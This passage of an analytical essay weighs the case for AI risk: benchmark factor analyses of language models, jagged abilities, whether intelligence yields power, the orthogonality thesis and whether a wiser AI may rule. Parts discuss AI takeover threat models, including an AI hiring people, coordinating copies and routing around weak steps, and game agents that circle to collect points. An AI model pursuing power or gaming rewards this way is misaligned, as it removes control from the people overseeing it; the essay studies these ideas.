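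Gould's objection applies to anyone who treats g as a substance that a machine could have more of. The correlations still exist, and a forecaster can use them without knowing their cause. But a forecaster can't assume that improving one ability will improve the rest. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be good at mental rotation, but learning new words won't make anyone better at rotating shapes.

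### Primates and other animals

Alexander argues that the pattern isn't unique to humans, because researchers have found something like g in rats and across species. In one study he cites, from 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland collected published reports of innovation, learning from others, tool use, deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food, such as grubs in bark) in 62 primate species. After correcting for differences such as how much attention scientists had paid to each species, they found that all five behaviours were correlated. Species that scored high on the common factor also had larger brains and did better on learning tasks in captivity. The analysis suggested that high scores had evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

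In a 2014 study, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species of birds and mammals on two tasks. In one, an animal saw food moved from a familiar hiding place to a new one and had to resist searching the old place. In the other, it had to reach food in a transparent tube by going round to the open end instead of grabbing at the front. Species with larger brains in absolute terms did better.

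Alexander presents both studies as confirmation of a general factor across species. The primate study is good evidence for that, at least for the flexible behaviour that interests primatologists. The second study is much weaker evidence because both of its tasks measure self-control, so it can't show that different abilities go together. Neither study tested abilities in which other animals beat us, such as finding prey by echo. A bat would do badly on tool use but very well on sonar, so adding tests like this would weaken any common factor.

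### Language models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI systems by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this for 591 models. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, repeated it on the smaller set of well-known models with scores on each of five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a bigger and more recent collection, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) looked at creative work.

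| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | about 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

Each of these figures is higher than the usual figure for people. Using only a few tests slightly inflates the first factor's share of the variance, because each test correlates perfectly with itself. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, for example, the first factor accounts for 70% of the variance with four tests and 64% with ten. This effect is too small to explain the gap.

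Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, starts from the other end. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that one number can describe a model's ability and then check how well it predicts the scores. Their formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. When α_b is 1, a model one unit more capable than that scores about 73%.

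Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The single number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The researchers say that one number can't capture everything a model can do, so the fit shows that the assumption is useful but doesn't prove it true. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse on a benchmark that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

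AI capability scores also seem to depend little on which tests are used, as with g in people. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between its own index and Epoch's, which uses a different set of benchmarks.

Alexander is right that AI systems better at one written task are usually better at others. Pinker's prediction about particular models was wrong, but these studies don't refute his point about what g explains, because none of them identifies the mechanism.

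### Is the common factor only size?

Gould's example of the cheese and the turtle raises a serious problem for the AI studies. Almost everything about language models has gone up since 2019, so any two benchmarks would correlate over time even if progress on one were unrelated to progress on the other. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model stood above or below the line. The average correlation between benchmarks was then 0.71. By the same arithmetic as for the four tests, the common factor in five benchmarks explains (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or 77%, of the variance, which is the share Krakauer reports. The passage of time therefore explains part of the common factor, but most of it remains.

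But models released in the same month can differ enormously in size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for how many parameters (numbers adjusted during training) a model has. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several separate capabilities, and those capabilities produce the benchmark scores. It fitted the data better than the usual factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared.

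This supports Pinker's comparison with cars, perhaps more than he intended. Expensive cars have good engines and good sound systems because someone paid for both. Similarly, a company that spends more on a language model gets one that is better at mathematics, translation and programming. Calling the result "general intelligence" may add no information beyond the model's size.

If making an AI system larger improves all its abilities at once, then its abilities do rise together, and companies know how to make that happen. Explaining the pattern by size is therefore no reason to worry less about AI risk. The concern about a machine that is good at science, hacking and persuasion doesn't depend on a single essence behind all three.

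A different explanation would weaken the AI risk case more. Krakauer notes that developers know the main benchmarks and train their models to do well on them. If a company works on mathematics, law and programming separately, its scores in all three will rise together, but only because it made three improvements. Abilities that nobody tests or sells might then not improve. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* raises a related worry, that ten benchmarks with one common factor may all be measuring the same thing. The existing studies can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would check whether larger models are also better at an ability that no developer had trained for.

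There is some evidence that the factor is weakening. Krakauer divided the models by period and found that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. He concludes that AI is becoming more diverse instead of converging on one general ability. However, the 64% figure comes from only four models, and he accepts that so few can't establish a second factor. He also reports that after he removed the common factor, most pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. Much of this follows automatically from removing the factor, because a model that is better at one thing than its overall level predicts must be worse at something else. For five benchmarks that depend about equally on the common factor, the average must be near −0.25 for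 any set of models. But competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated positively, as did simple arithmetic problems and programming, so models may well differ in a second way.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to picture AI on a line from narrow AI to human level to superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they start from a definition of intelligence close to Legg and Hutter's and conclude that there is no neutral way to weigh the many possible goals and environments against one another. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

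They also object to "human-level" as a milestone. People keep moving it, as they did when computers mastered chess and it stopped counting as a sign of human-level intelligence. The milestone also favours what humans happen to do well. Apes can presumably think in a general way but can't spell, and humans would do badly at echolocation by a dolphin's standards. Vision, grasping and reading other people's feelings also take a great deal of intelligence, but most discussions of general intelligence leave them out and focus on verbal puzzles.

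Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles ours, from strange intelligence, which doesn't. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and an AI system is stranger than either, since it didn't evolve and has no body to feed. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single field. One of their examples is the adversarial image, a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image-recognition program give an absurd label. Experiments have shown that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics had earlier taken such failures as proof that the programs understood nothing. Humans also fall for optical illusions, and we don't take this as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

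Neither one ridiculous mistake nor a high score on an IQ test shows how broadly capable an AI system is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current abilities "jagged" because leading systems pass hard professional examinations but still fail at some basic tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI made management consultants much better at some realistic tasks but worse at others that looked similar. Good average performance hides these weaknesses from users, and a small change in wording can be enough to cause a failure. Research on where the weaknesses lie is still at an early stage, according to *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026).

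An apt parody replaces IQ with a "football quotient", or FQ, which totals scores for skills such as dribbling, shooting and heading. The total is a fair guide to who is good at football, though it underrates goalkeepers. Suppose the test also has a written half on the rules. Among people, knowing the rules probably goes with playing well, because those who play learn the rules. GPT-4 would get a superb mark on the written half and zero on the pitch, while a trained monkey might do the opposite. The correlation depended on the test-takers having roughly similar bodies and brains. On this view, whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car is a bad question.

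The parody shows why a factor found among people may not apply to machines, and why one found among language models may not apply to robots. It is less effective against Alexander's comparison between successive systems of the same kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also rely too much on the claim that abilities correlate poorly. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner on human abilities, but a century of test results goes against him, at least for the abilities psychologists usually test. They write that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, but among language models on written benchmarks the correlations are strong.

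Strong correlations and jagged performance can exist together, because they come from different comparisons. Take some invented scores out of 100:

| | Mathematics | Making sense of a cluttered room |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 10 |
| Second model | 70 | 25 |
| Third model | 95 | 40 |
| A person | 50 | 95 |

Across the three models the two abilities rise almost exactly together, so a factor analysis would find one dominant factor. Yet the third model is far better than the person at mathematics and far worse with the room. The published factor studies compare models with other models, whereas the first premise of the AI risk case compares them with people. A strong common factor is a reason to expect the next model to improve on both tasks, but we can't infer from it how far a model trails people on the second task or whether progress will continue until it catches up.

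### How much generality does the case need?

Some versions of the case for AI risk assume that AI will have very broad abilities. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a widespread view among people who work on AI safety that AI will soon be far more capable than the best humans at "virtually every cognitive task". Strange intelligence is a good objection to that view, because if AI systems keep an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, there may always be something that people do better.

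The argument only requires AI systems to overtake people at the six abilities that bring power, which include research, hacking, persuasion and improving AI itself. A machine with all six would be dangerous even if it couldn't tidy a room. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a quantity. Brock (2026) observes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that a ranking doesn't have to measure an amount. The Mohs scale orders minerals by which one scratches which, and the step from corundum to diamond is a much bigger increase in hardness than the step from topaz to corundum. Similarly, an IQ of 140 isn't twice an IQ of 70. This is a fair criticism of people who draw a straight line through past models to predict a date for superintelligence. Even Ho and colleagues had to set the zero and the unit of their scale by convention. But the first premise only needs a ranking, such as "better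 than the best human at hacking".

It is still uncertain how likely the six abilities are to arrive together. If each has an 80% chance, as before, the chance of all six ranges from 26% if they are independent to 80% if they always arrive together. The factor studies make full independence implausible, but their benchmarks focus heavily on mathematics, science and programming, so they are most relevant to research, hacking and AI design. If those three always arrived together and the other three remained independent, the chance of all six would be 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%. Larger models may well be better at persuasion and at outwitting opponents too, but high scores in science and programming are weak evidence that they are.

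A jagged system would also be easier to stop than one that excelled at everything. Suppose a takeover required ten steps, and an AI system had a 99% chance of completing each of nine steps but only a 20% chance of completing the tenth. It would succeed about 18% of the time. It might improve its odds by finding a way around the weak step, hiring a person to do it, or working with another AI system that had different gaps. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* proposes this kind of collaboration to make AI better at science, by identifying the strengths of different models and combining them.

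Uneven abilities also make the danger harder to see coming. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people may expect AI to go through a roughly human-like stage before it becomes superhuman. An AI system that was already far ahead of us in the abilities that bring power, but still made mistakes no child would make, would never look human-level.

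## Would greater intelligence give a machine power, or better goals?

People who accept that machines could outdo us at research, planning and persuasion often reject a later premise of the AI risk case. Some dispute the third premise, that capability brings power, and point out that professors don't run the world. Others dispute the fourth, that an AI system's goals may conflict with ours, because they think a truly intelligent being would know better than to harm us.

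### Cats, emus and geniuses

Cegłowski uses a cat to argue that intelligence doesn't always bring power. Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than any cat, but he couldn't have talked one into a carrier. Einstein could have tried force, but he would have been using strength, not intelligence, and the cat might have put up a good fight. In the same talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski recalls the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s. The soldiers had trucks and machine guns, but the birds scattered and, in his telling, won. He also mentions a brilliant roommate who spent his days playing World of Warcraft. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the Hawking example almost ten years later.

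In the MIRI reply, Graves answers that an AI system that needed to move a cat could hire someone online to do it. An internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers and employ staff. People are also easier to influence with words than cats are, because they act on abstract ideas and long chains of reasoning. On the emus, Graves thinks repeated encounters favour the side that adapts. Humans fought rats with clubs and cats, then moved on to traps, poison and birth control. Rats have survived, but few people would want to be in their position.

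But hiring help takes money and a willing worker. Hawking could have asked an assistant to deal with the cat, but his salary and reputation would have made that possible as much as his grasp of physics. Grace finds little sign that intelligence alone brings power. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is a benefit but wouldn't let them dominate the world. Mensa, the high-IQ club, isn't a major political force, and elephants don't rule gnats despite being more intelligent.

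She contrasts Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from everything that other people worked out before him, and from banks, shops and telephones that let strangers cooperate. Even the best minds individually add little to what others have built up. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. A somewhat superhuman machine that could do the work of a hundred people would have supplied a thousandth of the labour.

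These comparisons all concern a single mind, but software can run in many places at once. Graves suggests picturing a data centre with an Einstein on every circuit board, each passing on what it learns to all the others. He also calculates that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has about 100,000 consultations. Britain's National Health Service handles roughly that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on a year of its records would have some 50,000 years of one doctor's experience. Grace guesses that AI systems would beat people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. In her history of human power, she credits our success to cooperation and shared knowledge, which is a good argument against a lone genius machine taking over the world in a week but a poor one against a hundred thousand cooperating copies.

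### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), the political commentator Richard Hanania argues that some problems, such as working out 5 × 5, are so easy that extra intelligence is wasted on them, while others are so hard that it hardly helps. He doubts that someone with an IQ of 160 would have a better plan for bringing democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 120, and he thinks no amount of intelligence would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and play American football for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania suspects that most problems are of one kind or the other, and that we overlook this because we are obsessed with the narrow range of tasks that separate clever people from the rest. He calls himself a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low.

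Social problems quickly get harder as more people are involved. A party of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three guests form 3 pairs and six form 15. A machine planning to take over the world would have to predict billions of people, along with their markets and governments.

The economist Noah Smith observes in Asia Times that by 2026 AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had defeated mathematicians for 87 years, yet most people were commuting and collecting their pay as before. As a possible explanation, he reports François Chollet's suggestion that intelligence has an upper limit, so improving it is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower higher, because a ball can only get so round. Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody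 can avoid because the events are partly random. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections.

They may be right about elections, but a contestant can predict poorly and still win by doing better than an opponent. Suppose a trader wins 51% of her even-money bets, the most anyone can win in her market. Her advantage wouldn't show after one bet, but after 10,000 one-dollar bets she should be about $200 ahead, give or take $100, with about a 98% chance of having made a profit. A machine that can run thousands of copies of itself can place a great many bets. Grace makes a related point when she lists competitive tasks among those where machines may have plenty of room to beat us. The trader's method can't win a coup, though, because a coup can't be repeated thousands of times.

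Hanania also argues that a machine would need experiments to gain new knowledge. A program can reach superhuman chess by playing against itself because a simulated game of chess is still a game of chess, but a simulated world is only a model, and someone has to test it against the real one. He argues that the machine would already need control of the world to run enough tests to learn how to control it. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, calls the limit "contact with reality" and says a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts".

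This does slow things down. If a new drug takes ten years, four of thought and six of trials, then a machine that thinks instantly still needs six. It can do better only by choosing more promising drugs to test or by running more trials at once. But the delay varies a lot across the six abilities that the AI risk case relies on. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, while a hacker finds out within seconds whether an attack on a copy of a program works, and someone who sends a million advertisements knows by evening which wording people clicked on. Hanania allows that an AI could patiently outsmart its rivals one step at a time without a master plan, but he replies that each step would be harder than the last, and that people and other AI systems would have time to respond. He adds that a clever enough machine would foresee this and settle for making its owner's paperclip company more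 efficient.

That last remark fits an AI system that faces a hopeless fight, but it is no reassurance about one that expects to win.

### Power that people hand over

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the word "intelligence" from the discussion. In passages that Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split it into capability and power, and argue that "slippery" talk of superintelligence has made it hard to think clearly about the future. They use "power" to mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI.

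On this view, a clever machine gains power only if somebody gives it a bank account, a password or a role in decisions. Grace had made a similar point, noting that machines may have no legal rights, that their wages go to their owners, and that people have good reason to distrust an employee whose motives they can't check. The third premise, that capability brings power, therefore needs rewording, because much of it is a prediction about what owners will choose to do rather than a law of nature.

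This prediction isn't reassuring, because owners gain from handing decisions to AI systems. A company whose AI system can send payments will outpace one that makes a clerk approve each of them. The AI doesn't have to outwit anyone for this to happen, and each decision may be sensible for the person who makes it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the handover to be slow enough for people to keep control. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to them, objects that a technology's impacts can be gradual at first even if it isn't ordinary. A slow handover would give people time to act, but they might not use it.

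Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments seems to avoid this dispute. By that definition, a more intelligent machine is better at achieving its goals, including gaining power. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) uses this definition to explain why a superintelligent paperclip maker would succeed in turning everything into paperclips. He writes that achieving goals is what this kind of intelligence is "defined to be good at".

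This makes "intelligence brings power" true by definition, so it doesn't show what any actual machine will be able to do. We judge today's systems by their proofs, programs and exam marks. Cegłowski and Hanania doubt that a system that excels at those would also excel at getting its way, and calling both abilities "intelligence" doesn't answer them. Legg and Hutter's formula also compares agents in the same environment with the same moves available, so a higher score means better results from an equal start. A grandmaster who gives up her queen and both rooks can lose to a club player, and a machine that owns nothing and can be switched off starts well behind a government.

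So the third premise depends on how many copies will run, how much they can do without waiting for experiments, and what people give them access to. Hanania and Grace give good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by one machine slightly smarter than we are, but neither shows that people would keep control over vast numbers of more capable machines after delegating much of the economy to them.

### The orthogonality thesis

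A machine's power matters less if the machine would use it well, and many people seem to expect that it would. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems become more moral as they perform better. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, as axes at right angles on a graph. Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", so a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

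Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't store a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means that the combination is logically possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it may still be hard to give a superintelligence the goal one has in mind.

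Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers prefer. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, and a machine's danger would come from its planning.

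The idea resembles the 18th-century philosopher David Hume's doctrine that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If you know there is a glass of water in the kitchen, you will go and get it only if you are thirsty. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact there is, including facts about good and evil, and still want paperclips. But Bostrom's claim could hold even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs might motivate by themselves but be overridden by a strong enough desire. A machine might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

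Cegłowski disagrees. He thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that a paperclip maximiser would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips. Graves, by contrast, gives the example of a corporation that tries to maximise shareholder value, a simple aim that produces a lot of complicated planning. And a machine with complicated or changeable goals wouldn't necessarily be kind, since human tyrants have complex motivations too.

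The orthogonality thesis is weaker than people on both sides often suppose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending the modest claim that bad goals are *possible* and then arguing as if they had shown that such goals are *likely*. The criticism is fair. The thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be good, but showing a serious danger also requires evidence about how developers will build these systems and what goals the process tends to produce.

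### Could reason supply the goals?

Immanuel Kant thought that reason does more than find the means to our ends. In his view, a more rational being sees more clearly what is right and is more strongly moved to do it. A modern version of this argument starts from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If moral realism is true, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers truths of physics, and then abandon a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible.

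Häggström calls this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it needs three contested claims to be true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can find them, and anyone who knows them is moved to act on them. Philosophers call the third claim internalism. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among those who specialise in the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. At most 41% can hold both views, and Dung thinks realists are less inclined to internalism than others are. Many internalists also add a condition, such as that the person is psychologically normal, which a machine might not meet.

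Dung has a neater reply to strict internalists, who hold that a real moral judgement would motivate the person making it. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong, yet feel no reluctance to be cruel. A strict internalist would accept that such a professor could exist, but say that he isn't really judging cruelty to be wrong. Similarly, if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strict internalism would imply that the announcement wasn't a sincere moral judgement, but everyone would still be dead.

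Other versions of the hope rest on psychology instead of metaphysics. Dung discusses Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other. Psychopaths, for instance, have certain cognitive deficits. If the same dependence holds for machines, it might be hard to build one that understands the world well but is indifferent to suffering. Dung answers that understanding morality isn't the same as caring about it. That answer seems hasty, because Railton is talking about responsiveness, which includes some caring. Railton's idea is a prediction about how minds develop, and it could be true even if the orthogonality thesis is too. Dung leaves open whether some broad abilities can be learned only by systems with certain goals.

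Another argument that intelligence leads to better goals comes from history. Dung's summary of the paper mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. But those scientists started with ordinary human attachments, which a machine might lack. Their example may show only how intelligence affects a mind that already cares about people.

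Even a machine that found the moral truth and acted on it might not spare us. Bostrom has considered a case in which only pleasure matters, and a superintelligence converts all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best design for that. He suggested letting the machine have almost the whole universe while people kept the Milky Way.

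### One word in two senses?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Cannon (2021) accept that a superintelligence might escape human control, and they accept the orthogonality thesis, but they deny that the two claims can be combined. They argue that predictions of superintelligence refer to *general* intelligence, which beats humans in virtually every field, while the orthogonality thesis refers to *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. This change in meaning would make the argument invalid, as it does in "banks hold money, and rivers have banks, so rivers hold money."

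They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier. It plays very well but isn't dangerous, because it never considers anything outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that electricity, money and human opponents affect its chances of winning. But they argue that a machine able to notice this should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth it.

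Müller and Cannon's best example is an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, the program can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it can't conclude that killing people is bad, that promises matter, or that some things are more important than Go. They ask why its reasoning should stop at such a convenient point.

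Häggström answers that it needn't stop there. He distinguishes *considering* a claim from *concluding* that it's true. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, but greater intelligence makes false conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing people is bad, other things being equal, is also false. If "bad" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing is bad and carry on, because following the commandments was never its goal.

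Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to give up its goal and devote itself to ecosystems instead. Its only standard for choosing between the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. He allows for odd exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and promise 10^17 paperclips if it does. Switching would then produce more paperclips, so the maximiser would rewrite itself.

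Müller and Cannon also discussed their paper on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* They read the orthogonality thesis as preventing an agent from even considering whether a world of pleasure is better than a world of pain. A critic replied that agents can consider whatever they like without being moved by it. Another asked readers to imagine being trapped in a simulation, surrounded by characters who feel nothing, where all of real humanity will suffer forever unless White wins a certain game of Go. Someone in that position would understand honour and promises perfectly well but would still bribe Black to lose.

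The critics are right about what the thesis says, and as a charge of invalidity the objection doesn't survive. The argument works with general intelligence throughout:

1. A superintelligent AI system could think about anything that people think about, including morality.
2. Thinking about morality, even correctly, needn't change what it wants.
3. So it could be superintelligent and still want something terrible for us.

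Müller and Cannon considered a repair of this kind, but thought it would need a good deal of support and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The second complaint seems mistaken, since a machine that sees what is right and doesn't care is one of the combinations the thesis allows. The first complaint is stronger, because Step 2 is a philosophical claim that a follower of Kant can reject without any logical error, and defenders of the AI risk case often treat it as obvious.

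Häggström's picture of a paperclip maximiser that keeps its goal is also open to doubt. It assumes a machine with one fixed final goal, and he admits to "a bit of circularity", because the stability of such goals is part of the dispute. People don't seem to have one fixed goal. We have many half-formed aims and no single standard for ranking them, and we often change our minds. Häggström attributes this to human confusion, but AI systems trained on human writing may share it. If they do, reflection could change their goals, and the direction isn't obvious. Stuart Armstrong suggested to him that goals might settle at a limited number of resting points, more than the one that moral convergence predicts and fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. The goals a system settled on would then depend on the ones its makers gave it at the start.

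Uncertainty about whether greater intelligence would bring better goals lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose someone would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. If they think there is a 20% chance that any superintelligence would be motivated to treat us well, they should lower their estimate to 8%.

### What training has produced so far

Dung thinks current methods already keep a system's goals separate from its abilities. In reinforcement learning, developers write a rule that awards points, and the system learns whatever behaviour scores highest. The same method can train a system to pursue almost any score, sensible or not. Some programs that play video games have learned to collect points by going in circles forever instead of finishing the race. Becoming very good at getting points did not change what they pursued. These were narrow systems, though, and Dung doesn't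 claim they settle what would happen with a machine that understood the world.

Language models learn from a great deal of writing about human morality, so they are a better test of whether greater intelligence brings better goals. But the results would be hard to interpret, because companies train their models to behave well at the same time as they make them more capable. If newer models became steadily kinder and more honest, that training might be the reason, and a developer who left it out could get a very different model.

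## Does better judgement give anyone a right to rule?

Suppose that greater intelligence did bring better goals, and that an AI system came to know better than any person how to run a country. Some people would conclude that it should be in charge. Wisdom of Crowds' *The People v the Oracle* anticipates the argument that once AI has more computing capacity than the people do, "the people should no longer rule". Written out, the argument goes:

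1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. The AI system knows better than any human which decisions those are.
3. Therefore the AI system should rule.

Knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone a right to rule, because ruling means giving orders and punishing people who disobey. The argument works only with a further premise, that whoever knows better may command.

Political philosophers know a version of this argument about human experts, and they call rule by those who know more epistocracy. In *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Lippert-Rasmussen describes two common democratic replies. One is that political questions have no true answers, only personal preferences, which is hard to believe about slavery or famine. The other is that political knowledge is spread evenly among citizens, which can't help once we have granted that the machine is wiser than everyone. The remaining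 reply is to question the missing premise that better judgement gives someone a right to rule.

### Rule by the wise, from Plato to Brennan

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares a democratic city to a ship. The owner is big and strong but a little deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about sailing. The sailors fight over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they call the one man who has studied the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato concluded that cities need expert rulers, by which he meant philosophers with decades of training.

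His comparison leaves out the choice of destination. A navigator who knows the way to Egypt has no right to take passengers there if they have paid to go to Sicily. Even if they would be happier in Egypt, they could still complain that he hadn't asked them.

Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, because they could follow reasoning but couldn't reason for themselves, and that they were better off with a master. He admitted that many people held as slaves were not slaves by nature. In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used the doctrine to defend the conquest of the American peoples.

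John Stuart Mill wanted nearly all adults to vote, including women, but in 1861 he proposed extra votes for the educated. He would have denied the vote to people on poor relief. He also insisted that the educated must never be able to outvote everyone else, a limit that makes little sense if knowing better gives a right to rule. The best-known modern epistocrat is the philosopher Jason Brennan, whose *Against Democracy* (2016) argues that ignorant and irrational voters do serious harm and that restricting their power could be just.

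People who claimed to be natural superiors usually designed the test of superiority themselves. This is a good reason to distrust the next claimant, but it doesn't settle whether being wiser gives anyone a right to rule, because we have assumed that this claimant really is wiser. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) raises the same difficulty for the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that no group of human guardians could have the knowledge and virtue that ruling requires. A superintelligence might appear to have at least the knowledge, so Dahl's defenders would have to say whether they object only to human guardians.

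### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. He explained it in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), during a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about educated voters. If whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws, we can find out whether Catholics have a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism is true. Catholics with enough power could settle the matter among themselves. Estlund thinks this can't be right, and that the argument is no better when it is made for economists. The same objection applies when the argument is made for an AI system.

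A doctor who was always right would be in the same position as the economists. If she told a competent adult that he would die without an operation, he would be foolish to doubt her, but she would have no right to operate if he refused. Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses a doctor's diagnosis to illustrate the theoretical kind.

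The example refutes the missing premise as a general rule, though a critic can say that politics is different because the patient mainly harms himself, whereas bad laws harm other people. Most of us do accept that officials may isolate someone with a dangerous infection, but a correct diagnosis doesn't give anyone the power to do so. The local health officer has that power because a law gave it to her, and an equally expert doctor visiting from abroad does not.

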